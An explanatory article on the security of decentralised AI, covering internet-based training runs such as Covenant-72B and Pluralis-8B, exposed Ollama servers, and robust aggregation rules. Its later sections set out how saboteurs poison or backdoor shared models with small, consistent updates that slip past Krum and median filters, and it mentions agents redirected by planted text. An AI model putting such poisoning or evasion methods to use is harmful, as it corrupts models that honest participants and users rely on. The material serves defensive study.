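# Decentralised AI security: the threats it addresses and the case for researching it

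## What is decentralised AI, and what does its security cover?

Decentralised AI security is the study of what can go wrong, by attack or by accident, when many independent parties train, run or supervise AI systems and no single operator controls all the machines. It draws on computer security, distributed systems theory and machine learning. Decentralised systems are still the exception among the most advanced AI. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center found that frontier-scale training and chip manufacturing remain concentrated.

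LLaMA-2-70B and Covenant-72B are language models of similar size that were trained differently. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B in the conventional way, on a cluster of tightly connected machines. In such a cluster, one company chooses the data, runs the hardware and decides which employees may log in. Covenant-72B was trained by participants who could join over ordinary internet links and leave at will, without anyone's approval (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which provide far more computing power than a gaming computer. Participants trained copies of the model on their own machines and uploaded the results to online storage, where a scoring program selected the contributions that went into the next version.

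Covenant-72B performed respectably against LLaMA-2-70B, scoring 67.1% to its 65.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 80.6% to its 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fully controlled, since data and training recipes differ, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, well behind the current frontier. A company training on its own cluster puts much of its security effort into keeping intruders out, whereas Covenant-72B was open to everyone, so its organisers had to plan for participants who cheat.

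### What counts as decentralised

The Institute for Decentralized AI, a research group started in September 2025, defines decentralised AI as AI in which independent parties share at least one of data, compute (processors), governance, oversight and benefits, and ideally all five. Its examples include federated learning, training by several parties, swarms and coordinated networks of AI agents, and any decentralised system that uses AI heavily, such as a market. The institute's launch announcement, *Call for Funded Academic Visitors at Oxford and Stanford* (Yu, 2025), instead listed compute, data, governance, control and outcomes. "Control" is stronger than "oversight", since a party may be able to watch a system without being able to steer it.

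This definition is very broad because one item out of five is enough. It covers a group of hospitals that trains a model through one coordinating server, as well as an open network that nobody can switch off. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, defines the field more narrowly as collaboration without central oversight. It treats federated learning as groundwork that falls short because a central coordinator still runs it. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) instead divides the system into six layers: model, training, compute, harness (the software that connects a model to tools and lets it act), identity and ownership. A project may decentralise some of these layers but not others.

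Covenant-72B shows why it helps to consider each layer separately. Independent parties supplied the processors, but their contributions passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and a validator chose which contributions to use. Anyone in such a central position can act as a safeguard but is also the obvious target for an attack.

Many people use "decentralised AI" to mean only projects built on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central administrator. Samuele Marro, who heads the institute, objected to this usage in a March 2026 interview with MPost, *Oxford's AI Researcher Samuele Marro On Decentralized AI And Blockchain*. He uses "crypto AI" for any project that combines AI with a blockchain, which can be entirely centralised, and "Web3 AI" for a set of commitments that includes privacy and resistance to censorship. He thinks blockchains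 are useful for payments and for contracts that execute automatically, but poorly suited to large populations of agents that deal with one another directly, because every transaction would have to go through a single ledger of limited capacity. Covenant-72B used a blockchain, Bittensor, to coordinate its participants, but other decentralised projects, such as a hospital consortium, don't need one.

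### How several parties train and run one model

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training means adjusting the weights. A computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how wrong the predictions are (the loss), and calculates how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each weight changes (the gradient). It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. Once training ends, people use the model by running new text through it with the weights held fixed, which is called inference.

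Training a large model takes thousands of processors at once, and in a conventional cluster these exchange results at every step. *Agora* (2026), which presents a system for training over the internet, explains that the processors normally sit together because standard methods are designed for delays of a few microseconds and links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Ordinary internet connections are far slower, so training across them requires participants to exchange less data. What they send one another depends on how they divide the work.

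Under data parallelism each participant holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. Covenant-72B followed this plan. In each round, all participants began from the same weights, θ. Participant *r* then trained alone for 30 steps and arrived at its own weights, θ_r. The difference, Δ_r = θ − θ_r, is its update: the change to the weights that it reports to the others. To make the update small enough to send, the participant kept only the 64 largest entries in every block of 4,096, stored them coarsely, and carried the remainder over to later rounds. This shrank the traffic more than 146-fold. Every participant then applied the average of the *R* updates that the validator had selected:

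θ_new = θ − α × (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_R) / R

Here α sets the size of the step; it was 1 for most of the run. Much of the security problem is visible in this line, because nothing in it depends on how a participant arrived at its Δ. Unless somebody checks, an invented list of numbers enters the average in the same way as the result of thirty steps of honest training.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model itself among participants. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (Covenant-72B has 80), and each participant can hold just a few of them. Each machine runs its layers and passes the intermediate results to the machine holding the next ones, until the stack is complete. In training, gradients then travel back in the opposite direction. Smaller machines can take part because none of them has to store the whole model. *Agora* applies this approach to consumer graphics cards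 whose owners connect and disconnect without warning. The approach also helps keep the model confidential, because no participant ever has the complete weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) builds on that property and aims to prevent anyone from extracting the full model from a participant's machine. The drawback of pipeline parallelism is that participants depend on one another, since a false result at one stage feeds into all the stages after it.

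Federated learning, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, resembles data parallelism, but its purpose is to keep the data where they are. Each participant, such as a hospital or a phone, trains on its own records and sends only an update to a coordinating server, which combines the updates and sends back the improved model. The participants get a model that draws on everyone's records without sharing the records, although the updates can leak information.

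An AI agent is a model with software around it that lets it take actions such as searching the web, sending a message, running a program or making a payment. The software feeds the result of each action back to the model, which chooses the next one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and affect one another through messages or by changing a shared environment. Its examples include trading agents that negotiate on market platforms and personal assistants that arrange appointments with each other. In an experiment for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Marro and his team had agents negotiate contracts with other agents they did not trust. The agents then wrote the contracts as programs on a blockchain so that neither side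 could back out (ARIA, *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*).

According to Schroeder de Witt, these agents differ from older networked software in that they reason flexibly and often communicate in free-form language. A conventional program rejects any message that isn't in a fixed format, whereas an agent will process almost any text, including text someone wrote to redirect it.

### What changes when nobody runs all the machines

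Security specialists usually work with three goals. Integrity means that nobody alters data, software or results without authority. Confidentiality means that only those with a right to information can read it. Availability means that the system works when people need it. All three apply to decentralised AI with little adaptation. A participant who submits a false update to a shared model damages its integrity, one who reconstructs a hospital's records from the updates breaches confidentiality, and a group that joins a training run and then stalls it attacks availability. Among agents, an assistant might follow a stranger's planted instructions (integrity) or reveal its owner's correspondence (confidentiality), and a flood of automated requests might halt a marketplace (availability).

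The operator of a data centre can defend these goals through its authority over staff and machines. It knows who its insiders are, vets them, restricts who may log in, keeps records, removes faulty machines and can install a software fix everywhere at once. But an attacker who breaks into that one operator may get everything, and Singh and colleagues count breaches of large central stores of health data among the reasons to decentralise.

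A permissionless system lets anyone who follows the protocol join without prior approval, so a stranger can become an insider. Decentralised projects need not be permissionless. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, two earlier training runs that Lidin and colleagues use for comparison, spread the work over the internet but admitted only approved participants. Approval removes some of the risk, but an approved participant can still make mistakes or be hacked.

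Computer scientists have studied unreliable insiders for decades. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described the problem as a story about Byzantine generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, though some of them may be traitors. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants. If one is told to attack but hears from the other that the order was to retreat, either the commander sent different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which from the messages alone. Lamport and his colleagues proved that, with ordinary unsigned messages, loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal.

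A Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way, whether through malice or a fault. The definition is deliberately pessimistic, so a defence that holds against Byzantine participants also holds against a broken memory chip, and its designer need not guess what an attacker will try. Federated learning and shared training pose a related problem, with lists of billions of numbers in place of the generals' orders.

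Guarantees of this type depend on the share of participants who are dishonest, but one person on the internet can register a thousand accounts. A tiny minority of people can thus become a majority of participants, which is called a Sybil attack. A promise to tolerate a third of participants being dishonest is worth little unless something makes each identity hard to obtain, such as an approval process, a deposit or a requirement to do real work. The Covenant-72B organisers relied on work, using a validator to test whether each participant's update improved the model. The validator penalised participants whose updates helped more on random data than on the data they had to train on, which made it harder to copy someone else's results under another name.

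Such tests are based on what a participant sends. A verifier, a party or program that checks whether a participant did the work it claims, usually has no access to the machine where the work was done. Singh and colleagues point out that privacy makes checking even harder, because anonymity lets malicious participants poison a system without being held accountable. Flaws in the shared software are also hard to fix, because each owner decides whether and when to install the correction. Agents are, if anything, harder to secure, since their owners may use different models and software and have commercial reasons to keep both private.

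### Shared models and agent networks

The field has two branches. One concerns shared models, which several independent participants train or serve together. The other concerns agent networks, where AI agents, usually with different owners, interact directly or through shared sites and markets.

| | Shared models | Agent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Participants who send false updates or results; outsiders who enrol under many names | Owners of hostile agents; outsiders who plant text for agents to read; agents that act in concert |
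| Targets | The weights, the private training data, users' queries, the progress of the run | Agents' instructions and access rights, the messages between them, the sites and markets they share |
| Victims | Honest participants, owners of the data, everyone who later uses the model | Owners of other agents, and people or institutions that depend on the same sites and markets |

The two branches call for rather different skills. In a shared training run, participants exchange numbers according to a fixed protocol, and a defender can at least specify what an honest contribution should look like. No comparable standard exists for the sentences that agents exchange. Schroeder de Witt argues that securing agents one at a time will not be enough, because several agents can each behave innocuously while their combined actions amount to an attack. He also notes that federated learning assumes largely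 cooperative participants, so its methods do not carry over to agents that pursue competing aims. A single system can still involve both branches, since the owners of an agent network can run it on a model that strangers trained.

### Where the field came from

Work on shared models has roots in volunteer computing, which predates the current interest in AI. Projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, and Folding@home, which simulates proteins, showed that members of the public would lend their computers to a common task. Singh and colleagues judge that these projects lacked sophisticated ways to verify or reward contributions. Learning@home, which Max Ryabinin and Anton Gusev proposed in 2020, adapted the idea to neural networks. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models*, it could cope with machines that failed but not with Byzantine ones,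 which may behave arbitrarily or maliciously, and nobody had demonstrated it on a model with more than 257 million weights. The same paper mentions a community of volunteers who used consumer hardware to complete a training run in 22 days, when a standard machine with eight processors would have taken more than three months. Early projects had to show that such training was feasible, and they needed to tolerate failures more urgently than they needed to defend against saboteurs.

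Research on the security of agent networks is newer. Schroeder de Witt, an engineer at Oxford, dates the introduction of "multi-agent security" to a workshop at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. In his paper, he aims to define the subject as a field and describes existing research as scattered among disciplines that seldom work together, including cryptography and game theory.

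The Institute for Decentralized AI brought both branches under one name. Yu announced it on 15 September 2025 as a project of the Cosmos Institute, which funds work on AI and human autonomy. Marro, a doctoral student at Oxford, founded the new institute. The Cosmos Institute's *New Decentralized AI Project and Philosophy x Entrepreneurship Series* (2025) introduced Marro as the organisation's first Incubation Fellow. The new institute was split between Oxford, Stanford and Austin, and opened with five funded posts for visiting researchers. It planned to spend most of its first year on security, especially the oversight of agent networks.

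The money came from the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the institute among 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, but does not give individual amounts. The institute's project is called "Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks". The forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported the fund alongside several philanthropic donors, so some of the largest centralised developers have helped pay for research on the security of decentralised AI.

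It is harder to establish how much the institute has done since its launch. MPost still presented Marro as the institute's head in March 2026, but ARIA's undated account of his work on contracts between agents does not mention the institute. It is unclear whether the institute is still active as of October 2026.

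## How much AI is trained and run outside a few data centres?

Independent parties train AI models together over the internet, but their largest runs have used roughly a thousandth of the computing power that large companies use to train their biggest models. Many more machines outside those companies run finished models than help train new ones, though nobody has a full count.

People use "decentralised" for several arrangements that raise different security problems. One company may link its own distant data centres. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives Microsoft and Google as examples. Because 10 gigawatts of electricity is hard to obtain in one place, a developer could divide a huge training run among ten one-gigawatt sites connected by dedicated fibre-optic cable. The company still owns every machine and employs the insiders. Independent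 parties may also train a shared model over the public internet, as the Covenant-72B participants did, and each of them has to consider the risks posed by strangers. Or people may download a finished model and run it on their own machines. They don't need to cooperate with anyone, but no central operator can see how they use it.

### How training over the internet became possible

Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. In ordinary data-parallel training, participants exchange updates after every batch. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (weights), each exchange would take about eight days at that speed. The full training run needs some 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

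In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that makes these exchanges rare. Participants train alone for many "inner steps" before combining their changes, as Covenant-72B's participants later did. According to Epoch AI, the DiLoCo team tested up to 500 inner steps between exchanges, which cut traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in performance.

The loss grows with the number of participants, because copies that train separately diverge. In later experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one participant to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times the compute of a conventional one. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it goes far beyond the eight participants in the experiments.

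INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained in 2024, was an early milestone for the method. It learned from a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Up to 14 approved participants trained for 100 inner steps between synchronisations. Each round took about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of synchronisation, so the processors spent 82% of the time on training. Epoch AI rates the model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a smaller, conventionally trained model that took similar compute, and infers that the loss of quality was modest. This inference rests on only one comparison, and the Qwen model specialises in code.

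Prime Intellect also shrank what the participants sent, by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32. This is quantisation. Another approach, sparsification, sends only some of the numbers. Covenant-72B took both much further. Each of the 64 values that a participant kept from a block of 4,096 took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block, since 2¹² = 4,096. The cost per parameter was therefore

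64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits,

against 32 bits without compression, which gives the 146-fold saving. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the update falls from 288 gigabytes to about 2. At 60 megabits per second, uploading it takes 4.4 minutes instead of 10.7 hours. In theory a tighter code could record each position in about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that such codes added too much overhead.

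It may seem surprising that a model can learn when participants discard more than 98% of each update. The explanation lies in the remainder that they carry over to later rounds. If Δ is the latest change to the weights and *e* is the stored remainder from earlier rounds, a participant computes

sent = Q(top 64 of (0.95*e* + Δ))

new *e* = 0.95*e* + Δ − sent

where Q rounds each value to 2 bits. Suppose a weight needs to move a little in the same direction every round, but never by enough to rank among the 64 largest changes. Its remainder grows until it does rank, and the participant then sends it. The factor of 0.95 makes old remainders fade gradually. Most of the information that matters arrives late instead of being lost.

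Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of computing, so that processors were training for about 94.5% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the connection limits they give, which are 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, one 2-gigabyte upload would take more than two minutes. Each participant also had to download up to 20 selected updates per round, or about 40 gigabytes, which would take more than ten minutes. Perhaps some transfers overlapped with training, or the real connections were faster. In either case, the example of 4.4 minutes covers only one upload, and under this design each participant's downloads grow with the number of updates included in the average.

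### What Covenant-72B amounted to

Even with compression, each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight B200 processors, a machine normally found in a data centre. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in a round and 16.9 passed the validator's screening. At least 70 took part over the whole run. Each round used updates from at most 20 participants, which makes 160 processors at eight each. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres hold the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, an older Nvidia processor.

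A common rule of thumb for the cost of training is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations.

Lidin and colleagues reported the Covenant-72B run in March 2026 and called it the largest of its kind by both model size and compute. The model narrowly beat the conventionally trained LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU, though LLaMA-2-70B had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. LLM360 K2 is a closer comparison, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training in a conventional cluster. Covenant-72B beat K2 on MMLU (67.1% to 65.5%) and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (56.8% to 53.8%), but scored lower on HellaSwag (80.6% to 82.9%).

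The chat versions of the two models differed more. Covenant-72B's version followed instructions better, scoring 64.7% against 45.5% on the IFEval test, but it did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (63.9% against 79.0%). These gaps may have little to do with where the models were trained, because each team chose its own data for the chat stage. The results support the claim that training over the internet can produce a model about as good as a conventionally trained one of similar size and cost, but they don't show that the method works at a thousand times the scale.

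### Pluralis's run on smaller machines

The company Pluralis uses pipeline parallelism, which suits smaller machines. However, the machines must pass intermediate results to one another for every piece of text. Snewin calculates in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that sending one such result over a 100-megabit connection takes about 5 seconds for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. At that rate, a forward pass through 32 layers on separate machines would take about three minutes, and training needs hundreds of thousands of passes.

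Pluralis solved this by changing the model's design. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token. In Pluralis-8B, this list has 5,120 entries. Pluralis constrained the layers so that everything they add can be described with about 51 coordinates. A machine sends only those coordinates, which cuts the traffic 100-fold. The receiving machine then rebuilds the full list exactly, using fixed information that both machines already hold.

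Pluralis-8B ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026. According to *Agora*, 330 outside machines, limited to about 60 at a time, helped to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. (Pluralis' web page *What is Agora?* gives 531.8 billion.) Gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090, were used in 55% of the machines, but many of the computers containing them were far from ordinary. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, and Pluralis says its runs combine home computers with machines rented from cloud providers and online marketplaces. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in.

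The system worked well despite unreliable participants. Over the 40 days, participants joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the run processed about 170,000 tokens per second for most of that time. For the same nominal processor capacity, it processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster of H100s. The model's error stayed slightly above that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster, though Pluralis stopped the reference run after 27,000 of 60,000 steps. The reference run also used the same compression, so the comparison measures how much unreliable machines raised the error, but not any increase from compression.

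Pluralis controlled much of the system. Outsiders could contribute machines only to the five middle stages of the pipeline. The company ran the first and last stages, admitted participants, and used its own machines to average everyone's weights. According to the figures in *Agora*, the first and last stages held 30% of the run's computing capacity. Pluralis also ran four machines in each middle stage, and if those matched its other machines, it supplied more than half of the capacity. Its engineers write that the run "was not decentralized", although it would qualify under the Institute for Decentralized AI's broad definition because independent parties supplied some of the compute.

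### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs, carried out over the internet, had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. That was about a thousandth of what the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used. But the computation used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold a year for frontier models. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five and a half years, so Epoch AI did not expect decentralised training to catch up this decade.

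Several runs have finished since then. The table applies the six-operations rule to each except Pluralis-8B, whose figure is the company's own measurement. The rule is rough, and for Psyche Consilience it gives about half of Epoch AI's upper figure.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
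| Node0 (Pluralis) | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

At 20-fold growth from Epoch AI's upper figure, the record would have reached nearly 6 × 10²⁴ operations by September 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest run in the table, used less than a tenth of that. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because so few groups do this work that one ambitious project could restore the trend. Pluralis also describes its September run as a test of new software, so its size is a poor indication of how large a run the company could manage.

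Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough processors. It considers this a bigger obstacle than slow connections, because developers have yet to combine many of the known ways to save bandwidth. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network attracted about $30 billion of equipment, and a similar sum would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site capable of a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Based on these precedents, Epoch AI suggests that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

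That range is too wide to support a firm conclusion. The Bitcoin comparison also depends on a reward large enough to make people buy equipment for the purpose, and it is unclear who would pay that much for a model trained by strangers. The big developers have little reason to, since they can afford data centres that train models more efficiently. Even so, a network well behind the frontier could train capable models, which matters for regulators who rely on training happening in large, visible facilities.

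### Generating text on scattered machines

Using a model requires much less coordination than training one, so some developers decentralise only part of the training process. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training then makes the better attempts more likely. Separate machines can generate the attempts, even with weights that are a few steps out of date, and send back only the text. Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-2, where more than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much compute as the machines that did the training. The project started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, and so avoided the expensive first stage of training. The company went back to centralised training for the follow-up, INTELLECT-3.

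The same approach works with ordinary computers. In Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs*, 14 Macs in four countries generated attempts for a model with 8.3 billion parameters, while a single B200 GPU did all the training. The model's success rate on questions about biomedical papers rose from 29% to 63%.

Most people who run a model privately aren't taking part in any joint project. They often use Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models. By default only the computer's own user can reach it, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning firm Censys to look for machines left open this way. Their study, *Silent Brothers*, found 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported that slightly more than 30% were in China.

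Far fewer machines were available at any one time. The scans detected 36% of the machines only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The scans could not detect private installations that their owners had set up safely, so their count isn't an estimate of how many people run their own models. The machines also don't form a network as Covenant-72B's participants did, because they have no common task and don't coordinate with one another. But nearly half used models compressed in the same format, so a single flaw in that format could affect tens of thousands of machines at once.

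Most of the models were modest in size, most commonly 8 to 14 billion parameters. But more than 48% of the machines advertised "tool calling", which allows a model to run programs or operate other software. SentinelLABS took this figure from the descriptions the machines returned and did not test what each could reach. A stranger could use an open machine to write spam at the owner's expense, and might be able to get private files from a machine with access to them. At least 201 machines carried standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. That is a small share, but the researchers could see only the instructions that a machine made public.

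It was often unclear who was responsible for these machines. Large cloud companies hosted about 32%, and they can shut down a customer's machine if someone complains. Another 32% were on telecom and residential networks, where the owner may be the only person with the authority to intervene and may not know that the machine is open. The researchers could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, and SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The share with no identifiable owner could well be higher, because knowing that a machine uses a home broadband provider does not reveal whose it is. The models' developers can do little either, because they cannot withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it.

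## How can a dishonest participant wreck a shared training run?

If the participants in a data-parallel run simply average their updates, one saboteur is enough to ruin the model. Take ten participants who each report a change to a single weight. Nine honest ones send +1 and the saboteur sends −100. The average is

(9 × 1 − 100) / 10 = −9.1,

so the weight moves about nine times too far, and in the wrong direction.

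Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a saboteur who knows the other updates can make the average come out at any value. In this example, sending −19 would produce an average of −1, which looks like an ordinary step. Weighted averages have the same flaw, because the only safe weight for a saboteur is zero, and nobody can assign it without knowing who the saboteur is. A faulty machine can do similar damage by accident, though less precisely.

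Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a dishonest minority. One such rule is to take the median, which for the ten values is +1, the same as without the saboteur. Another is to scale every update to the median size before averaging. All ten then have size 1, and the result is (9 − 1)/10 = +0.8. According to Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B's organisers scaled each selected update relative to the median norm (an update's norm is its overall length), so that no participant could dominate by sending a very large update.

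Scaling leaves an update's direction unchanged, which matters more in a real model than in this example because honest updates with billions of entries agree far less than nine identical +1s. Suppose only a tenth of each honest update's length lies in the useful direction they share, and the rest is noise that cancels out. With 20 participants, 19 honest ones move the model 19 × 0.1/20 = 0.095 in that direction. One saboteur who pushes in exactly the opposite direction subtracts 1/20 = 0.05, and two would make the net movement slightly negative. The tenth is only illustrative, and a saboteur would have to know the useful direction. But this calculation shows why the organisers also relied on the validator's tests, since an update like this would raise the loss.

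### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each weight separately. Let Δ_i[k] be the change that participant *i* proposes for weight *k*, with *R* participants in total. The coordinate-wise median is

g[k] = median of Δ_1[k], Δ_2[k], …, Δ_R[k].

The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values for each weight, a share β from each end, and averages the rest:

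g[k] = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)R), with β < 1/2.

If saboteurs are at most a share β of the participants, any of their values that remain after trimming must lie between values from honest participants.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares complete updates. They named it after a Bulgarian ruler who attacked the Byzantine Empire. If there are at most *f* saboteurs, the score of update *i* is

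s(i) = sum of ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖² over the R − f − 2 updates *j* nearest to it.

The server keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the others. In the example with ten participants and *f* = 1, each honest update has seven identical neighbours and scores 0, while the saboteur's update scores 7 × 101² = 71,407. Krum counts only the nearest neighbours because otherwise one saboteur could send an extreme update to shift the centre of the whole group, and a second could submit an update at the new centre, which the server would then select.

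| Rule | What the server keeps | Saboteurs tolerated | Out of 20 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Everything | None | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | The middle value for each weight | Fewer than half | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | The middle group of values for each weight | A share up to β, below half | 9 at most |
| Krum | One complete update | f, where 2f + 2 < R | 8 |
| Bulyan | A trimmed mean of updates chosen by a rule such as Krum | (R − 3)/4 | 4 |

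Tolerating saboteurs in this sense means keeping the error within some limit, which can still be large. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest participants submit −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average +0.1. Two saboteurs add −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the weight moves in the wrong direction even though the saboteurs are a minority and the median came from an honest participant.

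Krum also keeps only one participant's update, which is a drawback when people pool their machines to combine their work. Blanchard and colleagues suggest repeating the selection to keep several updates.

Guarantees against dishonest participants can weaken as models grow. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that, without strong assumptions about how honest gradients vary, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of weights. For 72 billion weights, that is a factor of about 268,000. The error in a real training run may be far smaller, but a guarantee this loose offers little reassurance.

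Better rules avoid this growth by finding directions in which the updates vary suspiciously and removing the outliers, but this takes a lot of computation. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule whose running time grows almost in proportion to the size of its input, and reports that it stopped many known attacks with little loss of accuracy. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) points out that most strong rules still need too much computation to achieve their guarantees on language models. Even when a rule does achieve its guarantees, small, consistent deviations can survive the filtering.

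### Small changes in the same direction

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that saboteurs can damage a shared training run without sending extreme updates. Honest updates differ because each participant trains on different examples, so saboteurs can keep their updates within that normal spread while all pushing in the same direction. Early defences relied on the assumption that a saboteur's updates had to be extreme.

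Krum is vulnerable to this because models have so many weights. Among millions of entries, every honest update has at least a few that lie far from the average. A hostile update with every entry slightly off can therefore be closer to the group than any honest one, and Krum then selects it. The saboteurs don't need to see anyone else's data, because they can estimate the spread of the updates from their own.

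In experiments by Baruch and colleagues, a dishonest 20% of participants were enough to degrade an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. The same attack worked against three defences, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, and could also plant backdoors. The researchers assumed that every participant's data came from the same source, which should be the easy case to defend.

Random differences between updates tend to cancel over many rounds, but a consistent bias adds up. Suppose each round adds random noise of size 1 and a bias of 0.1. After 100 rounds, the accumulated bias is 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the accumulated noise is typically √100 = 10. After 10,000 rounds, the bias is ten times larger than the noise. In real training, honest updates start to pull the model back once it has drifted. The drift stops when this pull balances the bias, but the experiments show that a model can be badly damaged by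 then.

One remedy is to reduce the noise in which a saboteur can hide. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) have each participant send a running average of recent gradients (momentum) instead of the latest one. With a typical momentum coefficient of 0.9, this averages over about ten gradients.

Baruch and colleagues consider sabotage less interesting than backdoors, partly because organisers will notice a run that fails. They can then exclude groups of participants in turn to see whether training recovers. This reasoning applies best to crude sabotage. If an attack makes the model only slightly worse, the organisers have no clean run to compare it with.

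### When honest participants disagree

Momentum smooths out random noise, but it cannot remove lasting differences between participants' data. In a group where equal numbers of honest participants hold the values +1 and −1, and one more honest participant holds either, the true average is close to 0. The median and Krum each return +1 or −1 instead, discarding the values of nearly half the group even though no saboteur is present.

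Karimireddy and colleagues compared plain averaging with two robust rules, Krum and the median, on handwritten digits. All 20 participants were honest, and some digits were much rarer than others. When the participants' data differed, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. The robust rules treated the rare digits as outliers, so the models trained with them mostly learned the common ones.

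Saboteurs can exploit the same weakness by copying one honest participant. Each copy is a valid update, so no filter can single it out, but together the copies give that participant's data too much weight. A defence designed for extreme updates can then do more harm than having no defence. With 5 saboteurs among 25 participants, accuracy fell to 64.27% with the median and 37.33% with Krum, compared with 92.73% with plain averaging, which has no defence.

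Karimireddy and colleagues propose a fix called bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less from one another than the original updates do. With groups of two, accuracy under the copying attack rose to 78.60% with the median and 53.15% with Krum. It rose from 78.93% to 91.17% with the geometric median, a rule that finds the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

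Bucketing also gives saboteurs more influence, because one bad update spoils its whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that in the worst case every saboteur lands in a different group. Five saboteurs among 25 participants would then control 5 of 13 groups, or 38% of the groups despite being 20% of the participants. The paper's method instead averages each update with its nearest neighbours, which gave better estimates of the honest average in its experiments.

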